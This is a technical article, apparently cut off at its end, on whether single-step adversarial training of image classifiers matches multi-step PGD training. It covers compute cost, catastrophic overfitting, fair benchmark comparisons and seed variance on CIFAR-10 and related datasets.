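# When single-step adversarial training matches multi-step training

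## The two ways of training and what it means for them to match

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning classifier to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong. In image classification, the usual setting, the alteration can be too small for a person to see. The method trains the network on altered images with their correct labels, and at every update it searches for new alterations to fool the current network.

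Most of the computation goes into that search. Single-step training uses one gradient step to find each alteration. Multi-step training uses several, often ten, and takes several times as much computation. Researchers have claimed more than once that single-step training works as well. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, called their single-step method "as effective as" multi-step training. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, added penalty terms to the loss and reported results "on par" with multi-step training. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared over twenty fast methods in one codebase and concluded that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass multi-step training. Judging these claims requires knowing how the two procedures differ and defining "match" strictly enough that two people applying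 the definition would reach the same verdict.

### The objective and the updates

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the weights of the network and L the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. E is the average over the data. The attacker adds the perturbation δ to the image. The L-infinity norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value, and limiting it to ε lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to ε. Researchers call ε the perturbation budget and usually write it as a fraction of the 0–255 brightness scale. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255.

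The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the examples the attack produces. Once the attack has found δ, Mądry and colleagues compute the weight gradient at x + δ and update the weights as usual. Single-step and multi-step training share the outer minimisation but differ in how much computation they use for the inner maximisation. Neither solves it exactly, because finding the true maximum is NP-hard (no known algorithm does it efficiently in general).

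FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, is the oldest of the shortcuts. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed taking the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moving every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Wong and colleagues trained with RS-FGSM, a variant that starts from a random point. It draws noise η uniformly from [−ε, ε] for each pixel, takes one gradient-sign step of size α from the noisy image, and clips the total perturbation to [−ε, ε]. They recommended α = 1.25ε.

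δ = clip to [−ε, ε] of ( η + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)) )

*Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) introduced N-FGSM, which draws stronger noise from [−k, k] and drops the clipping. By default, k is 2ε and α is ε.

δ = η + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y))

Multi-step training usually relies on PGD, projected gradient descent. PGD starts from zero or from a random point, takes a smaller step of the same kind, clips, and repeats:

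δₜ₊₁ = clip to [−ε, ε] of ( δₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δₜ, y)) )

"PGD-10 training" takes ten such steps per perturbation. In the experiments of de Jorge and colleagues each step has size 2/255.

Suppose ε is 8/255 and the gradient at one pixel is positive everywhere nearby. In units of 1/255, FGSM moves that pixel to +8. RS-FGSM with a noise draw of +5 moves it to +15, which is clipped to +8, but a draw of −5 leaves it at +5, short of the boundary. N-FGSM with a draw of +12 ends at +20, far outside the budget, and with a draw of −12 it ends at −4, which lowers the loss. PGD from zero, in steps of 2, reaches +8 on the fourth step and stays there.

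So the methods train on perturbations of different sizes. De Jorge and colleagues calculated that, with default settings, the average squared length of an N-FGSM perturbation is 7/3 times that of an FGSM perturbation, while for RS-FGSM the ratio is 101/128. N-FGSM can change a single pixel by as much as 3ε. Training perturbations may exceed the budget because it limits the attacker at test time, and de Jorge and colleagues regard the noise as data augmentation that happens before the attack starts.

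### Why one step can be enough

Suppose the loss were exactly linear in the image over the whole budget, with gradient g. Then

L(x + δ) = L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

and the attacker can choose each δᵢ without regard to the others. The most that one term can add is ε|gᵢ|, and it adds that much when δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ). This is the FGSM perturbation, so under linearity FGSM finds the exact maximum. The loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of g, which is ε‖g‖₁, or ε times the L1 norm of the gradient.

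For an "image" of three pixels with gradient (3, −1, 2) and a budget of 8/255, FGSM chooses δ = (8/255, −8/255, 8/255), which raises the loss by 8/255 × (3 + 1 + 2) = 48/255, or about 0.188. A perturbation proportional to the gradient, scaled until its largest entry meets the budget, would raise the loss by only 0.146, because it changes the second and third pixels by less than the budget allows. PGD would end at the same δ as FGSM, so its extra steps would not raise the loss any further.

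A real image has many more coordinates, and the small gains add up. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so at 8/255 the linear rise is about 96 times the average absolute slope. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that this accumulation explains why adversarial examples exist. They also noted that the sign step is exact for logistic regression, even though the loss is not linear. The loss depends on the image only through a linear score and always falls as the score for the correct class rises, so the perturbation that lowers that score most also raises the loss most. Their logistic model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on FGSM images, where each pixel could change by up to a quarter of the brightness range.

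On a linear loss, the random start in RS-FGSM makes the attack weaker. At the recommended step size, the average pixel ends about 0.86ε from its original value in the direction that increases the loss, so the expected rise in the three-pixel example drops from 0.188 to about 0.16. If the random start helps, it must be because real losses are not linear.

The loss is not exactly linear within the budget, but it is often close. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked FGSM training of a ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For most of the run, the average loss under PGD was at most 1.05 times the average loss under FGSM. They also measured the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget, which would be 1 for a linear loss, and found about 0.95. Vivek and Babu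 saw the two losses nearly match early in the FGSM training of a larger network, but late in training FGSM raised the loss far less than PGD did. The derivation does not rule this out, because a network can be nearly linear at one point in training and not later. Whether one step is enough therefore has to be tested for each budget and each network.

### What each update costs

The natural unit of compute is the forward-backward pass, in which the images run through the network once and the gradients run back once. A weight update takes one pass. Each attack step also takes one because the gradient with respect to the image requires a full pass through the network, as Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) explained in *Adversarial Training for Free!*. Training with K steps of PGD therefore takes K + 1 passes per update, a count that *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved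 Adversarial Training* (2020) also gives. Drawing noise and clipping take very little compute by comparison, and de Jorge and colleagues leave them out of the count.

| Training | Attack passes | Weight-update passes | Total | Relative to single-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no attack | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| FGSM, RS-FGSM or N-FGSM | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| PGD-2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| PGD-7 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
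| PGD-10 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 5.5 |

PGD-10 training thus takes 5.5 times as much computation as FGSM training. The literature often gives a larger figure. De Jorge and colleagues, for example, say PGD-10 takes ten times as much computation as N-FGSM. That is true of the attack alone, which takes ten passes instead of one, but both kinds of training also have to update the weights, which lowers the overall ratio.

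Measured training times match the count reasonably well. Wong and colleagues found that an epoch (one pass through the training set) took 104.94 seconds with PGD-7 and 25.36 seconds with RS-FGSM, a ratio of 4.1 against a predicted 4. Shafahi and colleagues reported 5,418 minutes for PGD-7 training and 780 for standard training, a ratio of 6.9 against a predicted 8. Pan and Yao timed PGD training at 6,954 seconds and N-FGSM at 1,941, a ratio of 3.6.

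### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training is prone to a sudden failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, or collapse for short. The network loses its robustness to multi-step attacks, often within a single epoch, while staying robust to the single-step attack used in training. In the run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed, collapse came around epoch 23 of 30. Test accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under an FGSM attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Pan and Yao note in their definition that accuracy on unaltered images usually stays high too, so someone who monitors only that and accuracy under the training attack will think the run has improved.

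### What parity means

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a specified attack at a specified budget. The multi-step reference is the multi-step model used as the standard of comparison. Parity means that the single-step model's robust accuracy is within a stated margin of the multi-step reference's under the same strong attack and budget, and that the two models have similar clean accuracy. All of these conditions are necessary because a looser definition would accept some false claims of parity.

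The collapsed network above would look robust if tested with FGSM, with 86.7% accuracy, but PGD fools it on every image. Its gradients no longer point towards its adversarial examples, so an attack that takes one step along the gradient misses them. This is called gradient masking. Comparisons therefore commonly use a stronger attack, such as PGD-50-10, which is PGD with 50 steps and 10 random restarts, or AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Both models must be tested with the same attack.

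Robust accuracy depends heavily on the perturbation budget. When De Jorge and colleagues trained and tested PGD-10 models on CIFAR-10 at a range of budgets, robust accuracy fell from 79.5% at 2/255 to 32.2% at 16/255. A robust accuracy figure therefore means little without its budget, and matching multi-step training at one budget is not evidence that single-step training will match it at another.

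Clean accuracy is the condition people most easily forget, and sacrificing it can raise robust accuracy. De Jorge and colleagues give an example with GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's form of FGSM training, which adds a penalty to keep the gradient's direction steady across the budget. Trained and tested at 8/255, GradAlign reached 48.1% robust and 81.9% clean accuracy, against 51.3% and 80.7% for PGD-10. When they trained it at a larger budget and still tested it at 8/255, robust accuracy rose to 50.6%, within a point of PGD-10. But clean accuracy fell to 73.3%, so this second model misclassifies about seven more ordinary images in every hundred than the PGD-10 model does.

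The margin needs to be stated, preferably before the experiment, because it can change the conclusion drawn from the same figures. The first GradAlign model is 3.2 percentage points behind, so it fails with a margin of one point and passes with a margin of five. Either margin can be reasonable, depending on how much a point of robustness matters to the user, but "comparable" without a number could mean either.

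This definition deliberately leaves out compute. A separate question is whether single-step training gives equal robustness for equal compute, meaning the same number of passes or the same hours on the same machine. The two questions can have different answers. For example, a single-step model might fall short of parity after 30 epochs and reach it after 165, by which point it has used as many passes as 30 epochs of PGD-10. "Free" training, the method of Shafahi and colleagues, is a milder but real example. It gets the image gradient and the weight gradient from one shared pass, so each update takes half as much compute as an FGSM update. To get comparable results, De Jorge and colleagues trained it for 96 epochs, compared with 30 for the other methods, so it used 1.6 times as much compute as FGSM training.

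Wong and colleagues also compared how long each method takes to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. RS-FGSM took 6.34 minutes and PGD-7 took 17.49, even though PGD-7 needed fewer epochs (10 against 15). Single-step training is therefore the better choice for someone who needs only 45%. The comparison doesn't show whether the two methods match, because it stops at 45% and PGD-7 may have been able to reach a higher accuracy than RS-FGSM with further training.

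## Making the comparison fair: reference model, training recipe and cost

Two comparisons of N-FGSM with PGD training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 reached opposite results. De Jorge and colleagues found PGD-10 training 3.2 points ahead, with 51.3% robust accuracy under PGD-50-10 against 48.1% for N-FGSM. Pan and Yao found N-FGSM 6.8 points ahead, with 53.1% under a 50-step PGD attack against 46.3% for PGD training. PGD-50-10 adds restarts, but that is unlikely to reverse the order. The bigger difference is in the training recipe, which here means everything about training other than the search for perturbations: the network, the schedule, the handling of images and labels, and the choice of weights to keep at the end. With Pan and Yao's newer recipe, N-FGSM scored five points higher than in the earlier comparison and PGD training scored five points lower.

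Pan and Yao built the FastAT Benchmark to compare training methods under the same recipe. Public leaderboards rank models that differ in network, length of training and data, so a high rank may have little to do with the training method. Pan and Yao reimplemented every method and trained each model for 100 epochs, using no images from outside the dataset. They used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and the closely related PreActResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes, with four times as many pixels per image). All methods share one optimiser, with batches of 128 images, an initial learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9, weight decay of 0.0005 and a single-cycle learning rate schedule. Pan and Yao ran each method with three random seeds, tested it with PGD, AutoAttack and an attack they had developed with colleagues, and recorded training time and peak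 memory.

Even this protocol includes two PGD models, which score six points apart under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Most single-step methods score between them, so whether single-step training "surpasses PGD" depends largely on which PGD model is used for comparison.

### The attack that trains the reference

"Multi-step training" covers attacks of very different strength. Besides their PGD-10 reference, de Jorge and colleagues trained a model with PGD-2, using a step size of ε/2. At large perturbation budgets, PGD-2 training collapsed, much as FGSM training does. A claim that N-FGSM beats a multi-step method at such a budget could therefore be true but rest on a comparison with a collapsed model.

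Step size matters as much as the number of steps. Starting from the original image, K steps of size α can move a pixel by at most Kα. The PGD-10 reference uses steps of 2/255, so it can move a pixel by up to 20/255, which is enough for budgets of 8/255 and 16/255 but not 24/255. Ten steps of 0.5/255 would cover only 5/255, so at a budget of 8/255 the reference would never train on a full-sized perturbation. It would probably have higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy than a proper PGD-10 model, and a single-step method could look equal to it. A simple check is to double the number of steps and retrain. If robust accuracy rises noticeably, the original reference was too weak.

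Pan and Yao do not state how many steps their PGD training takes, and their timings do not settle the matter. Let p be the time that one forward-backward pass per update adds over the whole run, and F the time for everything else. N-FGSM makes two passes and PGD makes K + 1, so on CIFAR-10

2p + F = 1,941 seconds and (K + 1)p + F = 7,027 seconds

This gives p = 565 and F = 811 with K = 10, and p = 848 and F = 245 with K = 7. Both are plausible. According to the Pan and Yao project page, each run loads one configuration file of shared settings and another for the method, so anyone quoting their PGD results should first check the number of steps and the step size in those files.

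### Network and schedule

Larger networks usually reach higher robust accuracy. If a paper compares a single-step result on WideResNet-28-10 with a published PGD result on ResNet-18, a much narrower network, the extra capacity can hide a real gap between the methods. Using the same network for both methods removes this problem, but the result may not hold for other networks.

The length of the training schedule can also make a comparison unfair, though less obviously. When De Jorge and colleagues trained for longer than their usual 30 epochs, N-FGSM did not collapse, but its robust accuracy fell from 48.5% at the best checkpoint to 36.6% at the last. GradAlign fell from 47.9% to 36.2%. The cause is robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images while it falls on the test images. It affects PGD training too. Comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's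 last could therefore create a gap of about twelve points between two equally good methods. Pan and Yao avoid this by choosing every checkpoint in the same way, on images held out from training.

With the best checkpoint, N-FGSM did only 0.4 points better on the long schedule than on the short one, and GradAlign did slightly worse. So single-step methods don't necessarily benefit from more epochs, even though they can run more of them with the same compute.

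### Augmentation and label smoothing

The benchmark's augmentation is mild. Pan and Yao pad each image by four pixels, crop it at random and sometimes flip it horizontally. Stronger augmentation can change the results, but its effect depends on the rest of the recipe. Contrary to earlier findings, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues found in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* that augmentation can significantly raise robust accuracy when combined with weight averaging. An experimenter who tests augmentation without weight averaging could conclude that it is useless and leave it out of a reference model that would have gained from using both.

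N-FGSM is harder to compare fairly with PGD because de Jorge and colleagues consider its noise a form of data augmentation. They found that noise alone gives no significant robustness against larger attacks, so the gradient step is still necessary. But a PGD model trained on ordinary images differs from an N-FGSM model in both the noise and the number of steps. Isolating the effect of the steps would also require training a PGD model that adds the same noise first and then searches around the noisy image.

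Label smoothing lowers the correct class's target probability below 1 and divides the remainder among the other classes, which discourages extremely confident predictions. The benchmark uses a smoothing factor of 0.4. In the standard form with ten classes, this gives the correct class a target probability of 0.64 and each of the others 0.04. Smoothing can raise accuracy under gradient attacks such as PGD more than under AutoAttack, so if only one of the two models uses it, a PGD test may exaggerate that model's advantage.

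### Weight averaging and the two PGD references

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network, whose weights w̄ follow the trained weights w slowly:

w̄ ← 0.9995 · w̄ + 0.0005 · w

The experimenter tests the averaged weights w̄ and discards the unaveraged weights w. With a decay rate of 0.9995, the average mostly reflects the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs of CIFAR-10 if the average changes after every batch. In the benchmark, averaging the weights made PGD training only about one per cent longer.

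Pan and Yao write that they apply averaging to every method, but they also report results for PGD-AT and PGD-AT-WA, where WA stands for weight averaging. The two models differ on every dataset:

| Dataset | PGD, plain: clean | PGD, plain: AutoAttack | PGD, averaged: clean | PGD, averaged: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.35% | 44.33% | 82.36% | 50.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.11% | 21.44% | 57.62% | 26.90% |
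| Tiny-ImageNet | 51.37% | 17.04% | 48.07% | 19.77% |

The memory figures suggest that plain PGD is the only one of the four methods that doesn't keep a second copy of the weights. On CIFAR-10, its memory use peaks at 1.30 GB, while averaged PGD, RS-FGSM and N-FGSM all peak at 1.39 GB. The difference is also 0.09 GB on Tiny-ImageNet, although the larger images increase all other memory use. A second copy of the weights would produce the same difference on both datasets, because its size hardly depends on the size of the images.

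If so, a comparison with plain PGD sets averaged single-step models against an unaveraged multi-step model. Of the nineteen fast methods in the CIFAR-10 results, fourteen are at least a point above plain PGD under AutoAttack, and none reaches averaged PGD. N-FGSM, at 47.77%, is 3.4 points above plain PGD and 2.7 points below averaged PGD. Pan and Yao's abstract claims that single-step methods can surpass PGD training, which is easy to justify if the reference is plain PGD. In the body of the paper, they mostly compare with averaged PGD and claim only that the best single-step methods are highly competitive.

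Plain PGD also looks weak next to older results. It has 46.3% robust accuracy under a 50-step attack after 100 epochs, whereas the PGD-10 model of de Jorge and colleagues had 51.3% after 30 epochs, under an attack with restarts. Robust overfitting during the longer run, partly corrected by averaging, is a more likely cause than training steps that were too few or too small. Those would presumably have hurt the averaged model as well, but it reaches 54.2%.

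Pan and Yao argue that applying a technique such as averaging to every method gives none of them an advantage. This holds only if averaging helps every method equally, and a method that overfits more has more to gain. The direct test is to train a single-step and a multi-step model, each with and without averaging, and compare all four. The benchmark includes PGD with and without averaging but only one version of each single-step method, so the fair comparison it supports is with averaged PGD.

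Taking the single-step and multi-step results from different papers is even worse. Within each paper, N-FGSM is behind the best PGD model. But the benchmark's N-FGSM model has 53.1% robust accuracy under PGD-50, which is higher than the 51.3% that de Jorge and colleagues' PGD-10 model had under PGD-50-10. A reader who compared only these two figures would conclude that single-step training had overtaken multi-step training.

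### Extra data and tuning

Pan and Yao ban outside and synthetic images because leading entries on public leaderboards train on hundreds of millions of generated ones. If only the single-step model gets such images, they can hide a weakness in its training. Pan and Yao also warn that a very large synthetic set may contain images close to the test set, which would make robustness look better than it is. Giving both models the same extra data is fair, but it may change whether single-step training matches multi-step training, so results with and without the extra data belong in separate comparisons.

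Tuning effort is harder to equalise because papers seldom report all of it. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) points out that several fast methods need extensive tuning for each dataset and network to avoid collapse, which defeats the purpose of fast training. Its own method adapts the size of the attack step during training and uses the same settings in all experiments. Each competing method was given the single best configuration from earlier work. This comparison is fair for a user who doesn't intend to tune anything, but less fair as a test of how good each method can get, because it understates methods whose best settings vary between datasets.

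De Jorge and colleagues used N-FGSM's default noise in all but one of their experiments with PreActResNet-18, whereas GradAlign needed a different penalty strength for every budget. On the longer schedule, GradAlign's default of 0.2 failed to prevent collapse at 8/255, so they searched again and settled on 0.632. With WideResNet-28-10 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, they found no competitive setting for GradAlign at 6/255 and above, but were careful not to claim that none exists. A reader who saw only the accuracy could easily blame the method for what may be an incomplete search for settings.

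The benchmark standardises the settings that all methods share, but Pan and Yao do not say how much they tuned the settings specific to each method. They also helped to invent LIET and FGSM-UAP, two of the stronger methods in the benchmark, and probably know how to tune those better than the others. There is no sign that this distorted the results, but independent runs of the same code would be more useful here than more precise figures.

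Tuning also reduces the time that single-step training saves. On the benchmark's CIFAR-10 timings, four N-FGSM runs take 7,763 seconds, longer than one run of averaged PGD. If the single-step method needs a search over ten settings and the multi-step method works with its defaults, single-step training takes longer overall. Multi-step training may need some tuning too, so a fair report gives the number of trial runs for each method.

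### Matching clean accuracy

Like GradAlign, N-FGSM can gain robust accuracy at the expense of clean accuracy when it trains at a larger budget than the test uses. The table gives the results of de Jorge and colleagues for N-FGSM, with their ordinary PGD-10 model for comparison:

| Training | Training budget | Clean accuracy | PGD-50-10 accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 8/255 | 80.6% | 48.1% |
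| N-FGSM | 12/255 | 71.5% | 50.2% |
| N-FGSM | 16/255 | 63.2% | 46.5% |
| PGD-10 | 8/255 | 80.7% | 51.3% |

Training at 12/255 narrows N-FGSM's gap from 3.2 points to 1.1 but lowers clean accuracy by nine points, a loss of more than four points for each point of robustness gained. At 16/255, the gap and clean accuracy are both worse than at 12/255.

De Jorge and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they lengthened only the gradient step and kept the noise at 2ε. Robust accuracy rose but clean accuracy fell, so they left the default step at ε. A longer step also needs enough noise to prevent collapse. With noise of only ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.7% robust accuracy, but training with a step of 1.5ε collapsed to 0%.

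Trading clean accuracy for robust accuracy, or the reverse, can make either single-step or multi-step training look better. In the benchmark, N-FGSM has higher robust accuracy than plain PGD but lower clean accuracy (78.6% against 85.4%), so part of its lead may come from a different balance between the two. GAT, a single-step method that adds a penalty to smooth the loss, is easier to compare with plain PGD because its clean accuracy is almost the same, at 85.1%. Its AutoAttack accuracy is 4.8 points higher. The comparison between GAT and averaged PGD is less clear, because GAT has 2.7 points more clean accuracy but 1.3 points less robust accuracy.

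It is best to train each method at several strengths, plot robust accuracy against clean accuracy, and compare the curves at equal clean accuracy. If there is only enough compute to train one model per method, the paper should at least report both accuracies and avoid calling a method better based on only one of them.

### Time and memory

Counting passes gives a ratio of 5.5 between PGD-10 training and plain single-step training. The measured savings in the benchmark are smaller, and for one method on Tiny-ImageNet there is no saving at all:

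| Method | CIFAR-10 time | Relative to N-FGSM | Tiny-ImageNet time | Relative to N-FGSM | Tiny-ImageNet memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 1,941 s | 1.0 | 8,163 s | 1.0 | 4.56 GB |
| LIET | 2,605 s | 1.3 | 11,463 s | 1.4 | 4.61 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 2,647 s | 1.4 | 11,200 s | 1.4 | 18.57 GB |
| GradAlign | 5,612 s | 2.9 | 35,944 s | 4.4 | 6.76 GB |
| PGD, averaged | 7,027 s | 3.6 | 28,573 s | 3.5 | 4.56 GB |

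This is partly because many "single-step" methods do more than take one step. LIET, which tries to prevent collapse by removing label information from the perturbations, also compares the network's outputs on the original and altered images, so it has to run the original image through the network too. A forward pass alone takes roughly a third of the computation of a forward-backward pass, so this raises the count from 2 forward-backward passes to at least 2.3, or to 3 if the gradients also run back through the original image. PGD-10's 11 passes are only 3.7 times as many as 3. GradAlign needs more computation because its penalty involves a gradient of a gradient. De Jorge and colleagues put its computation at three times that of FGSM, which agrees well with the CIFAR-10 timing, but on Tiny-ImageNet GradAlign took longer than averaged PGD.

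Validation shrinks the saving further, because it costs the same whichever way the model trains. Pan and Yao hold out 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and use PGD-10 on them to choose the checkpoint. If they do this after every epoch, and count it in the training time, validation takes 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 passes of a single image. An epoch of N-FGSM training takes 49,000 × 2 = 98,000, and an epoch of PGD-10 training takes 49,000 × 11 = 539,000. With validation included, the ratio falls from 5.5 to

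(539,000 + 10,000) / (98,000 + 10,000) ≈ 5.1

A heavier validation attack would nearly eliminate the difference. Running PGD-50-10 on 10,000 images takes up to five million passes, and doing this every epoch would lower the ratio to about 1.1. Loading images and updating weights also take time that does not depend on the number of attack steps. It helps to report the pass count, training time and validation time separately, with both times measured on the same machine.

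Extra PGD steps add time but no memory, since each step can reuse the space of the one before, and averaged PGD peaks at the same 4.56 GB as N-FGSM. FGSM-PGI needs four times as much memory because it starts each perturbation from gradient information saved earlier in training. Storing one perturbation for each of 98,000 Tiny-ImageNet training images, at four bytes per value, takes 4.8 GB, and the method uses 14 GB more than N-FGSM, about the size of three such copies. A 12 GB graphics card could run averaged PGD on Tiny-ImageNet but not this version of FGSM-PGI, even though FGSM-PGI would finish in well under half the time on a larger card.

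## How many runs a claim needs, and how collapse is hidden

A number called the seed fixes the random choices in training a network: the initial weights, the order of the images and, in many single-step methods, the noise. Changing the seed usually moves robust accuracy by a few tenths of a point in multi-step training, but in single-step training it can determine whether the network collapses. Even a fair comparison can therefore give the wrong answer with too few runs.

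### Averages over three seeds

The spread over Pan and Yao's three seeds varies widely between methods, as these AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 show:

| Training | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, averaged | 50.49% | 0.15 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 0.41 |
| ZeroGrad | 45.94% | 2.19 |
| RS-FGSM | 43.09% | 5.33 |
| ELLE | 32.46% | 25.27 |

ELLE adds a penalty that keeps the loss close to linear around each image. Pan and Yao do not list its individual runs, but the mean and standard deviation allow a rough estimate. No method in the benchmark averages above 50.5%. If no ELLE run did much better than that, the only scores that fit are two near 47% and one near 3%. In that case, no run scored near the mean of 32%. Leaving out the failed run would also mislead, because the remaining average of 47% would put ELLE almost level with N-FGSM and hide that one run in three failed.

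The RS-FGSM figures are harder to interpret because they could come from two runs near 46% and one near 37%, or from runs at 38%, 43% and 48%. The standard error of the mean is 5.33/√3, or 3.1 points, and with only three runs a 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors either way, about 13 points. RS-FGSM's 7.4-point gap behind averaged PGD could therefore be chance. The interval is only a rough guide, because it assumes a normal distribution and collapse tends to produce two clusters. N-FGSM's gap is 2.7 points, and the same calculation gives a margin of about one point, so three seeds are enough to show that it is behind.

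A method's results can vary little between runs on one dataset and widely on another. N-AAER is N-FGSM plus a penalty on adversarial examples with unusually low loss. Its standard deviation was 0.18 on CIFAR-10, but on Tiny-ImageNet it averaged 8.74% with a standard deviation of 11.65.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, reports individual runs of a "base method" that often collapses. The method is a form of single-step training with two penalties that keep the network's outputs on original and altered images close together. Two of its four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, scoring 7.57% and 7.48% under AutoAttack, while the other two averaged 50.67%. The average of all four is 29.1%, but someone who excluded the collapsed runs as bad luck would report 50.67%, slightly more than averaged PGD.

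Collapse can be hidden even when nobody discards runs. If half of a method's runs collapse, three runs with different seeds will all avoid collapse one time in eight. A group that tries eight such methods with three seeds each can expect one to look stable, and will most likely publish that one. Pan suspects that luck contributed as much as design to the selection of the best published fast methods.

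Frequent collapse also uses up the time single-step training saves. One run of the base method takes 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for PGD training. If half the runs fail and none is stopped early, one usable model takes two runs on average, or 2.1 hours.

### Which checkpoint to test

De Jorge and colleagues tested the final weights from plain FGSM training at 8/255, which scored 0.0% under AutoAttack. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the same method scores 37.28%, with a standard deviation of only 0.30. But they tested the checkpoint selected on held-out images, which can predate the collapse. The benchmark also uses ResNet-18 instead of PreActResNet-18, trains for 100 epochs instead of 30, and adds label smoothing and weight averaging.

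Wong and colleagues ran a cleaner test by trying early stopping within a single set-up. Under PGD-50-10, plain FGSM training scored 0.00% at the end of the run and 38.86% with early stopping. Early stopping also raised RS-FGSM from 0.00% to 40.38% at a step of 16/255, which is too long to be safe. The choice of checkpoint can therefore account for nearly all of a difference this large.

However, early stopping leaves the models only partly trained. It lowered the clean accuracy of plain FGSM from 85.2% to 71.1%, while PGD-7 training in the same set-up had 82.5% clean and 50.7% robust accuracy. The benchmark's plain FGSM model has a similarly low clean accuracy of 69.2%. Only an early checkpoint is usable because the training run later fails, yet the model's robust accuracy alone would suggest a mediocre but reliable method.

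Both checkpoints are worth testing, because the final weights usually reveal whether the run collapsed and the selected checkpoint is the model a careful user would keep. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) uses them for these two purposes, but it selects the best model by PGD-10 accuracy on the test images. This makes the reported accuracy slightly too high, because the selection favours checkpoints that happened to do well on those images. Selecting the checkpoint on held-out images avoids this bias.

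Reporting only the selected checkpoint can even put an unstable method ahead of a stable one. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the larger budget of 16/255 and reported both checkpoints, with the number of stable runs out of three:

| Training | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, final weights | Stable runs |
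|---|---|---|---|
| NuAT | 18.43% | 18.06% | 3 of 3 |
| GradAlign | 17.02% | 0.00% | 0 of 3 |
| RS-FGSM | 12.63% | 0.00% | 0 of 3 |
| ZeroGrad | 12.07% | 10.87% | 3 of 3 |

When methods are compared at their best checkpoints, GradAlign is five points ahead of ZeroGrad and close to NuAT, but it collapsed in every run and the other two never did.

Checking only the final weights can also miss a collapse, because a network can recover from one and only the full training history would show it. Zhao and colleagues took networks that had collapsed during RS-FGSM training and trained them for one epoch on unaltered images before resuming adversarial training. When they updated all the weights in that epoch, the final models scored 15.11% under AutoAttack instead of 0.00%, and all three runs counted as stable.

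### Telling collapse from robust overfitting

De Jorge and colleagues attribute N-FGSM's drop in robust accuracy on the long schedule, from 48.48% to 36.56%, to robust overfitting, which is a slower decline than collapse. They plotted the network's accuracy throughout training to check whether it had collapsed and then partly recovered, and found no collapse.

*Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (2024) reports almost the same result from 200 epochs of training, with the learning rate cut tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Over three seeds, N-FGSM ended at 36.98% with a standard deviation of 0.34. On the same schedule, RS-FGSM ended at 0.00% in every run, with 91.21% clean accuracy. Robust overfitting lowers robust accuracy, but the drop was predictable here, since two groups got final accuracies within half a point of each other.

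*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), which drew attention to robust overfitting, found that robust error on CIFAR-10 rose by 8.2 points between the best and final checkpoints of multi-step training. A drop in robust accuracy of this size in a single-step run therefore isn't evidence of a weakness peculiar to single-step training. Robust overfitting and collapse may still share a mechanism. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) argues that in both cases the network forgets features that several classes have in common, gradually in robust overfitting and almost completely in collapse.

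Counting collapses requires a rule that separates them from other drops in accuracy. Pan counts a collapse when accuracy under PGD-10 on the validation images falls by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three epochs, while accuracy under FGSM stays above 30%. N-FGSM's twelve-point decline is too small to count. The rule is precise enough for others to apply to the same training logs, but it can miss a collapse that PGD-10 fails to detect.

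### What happens during the fall

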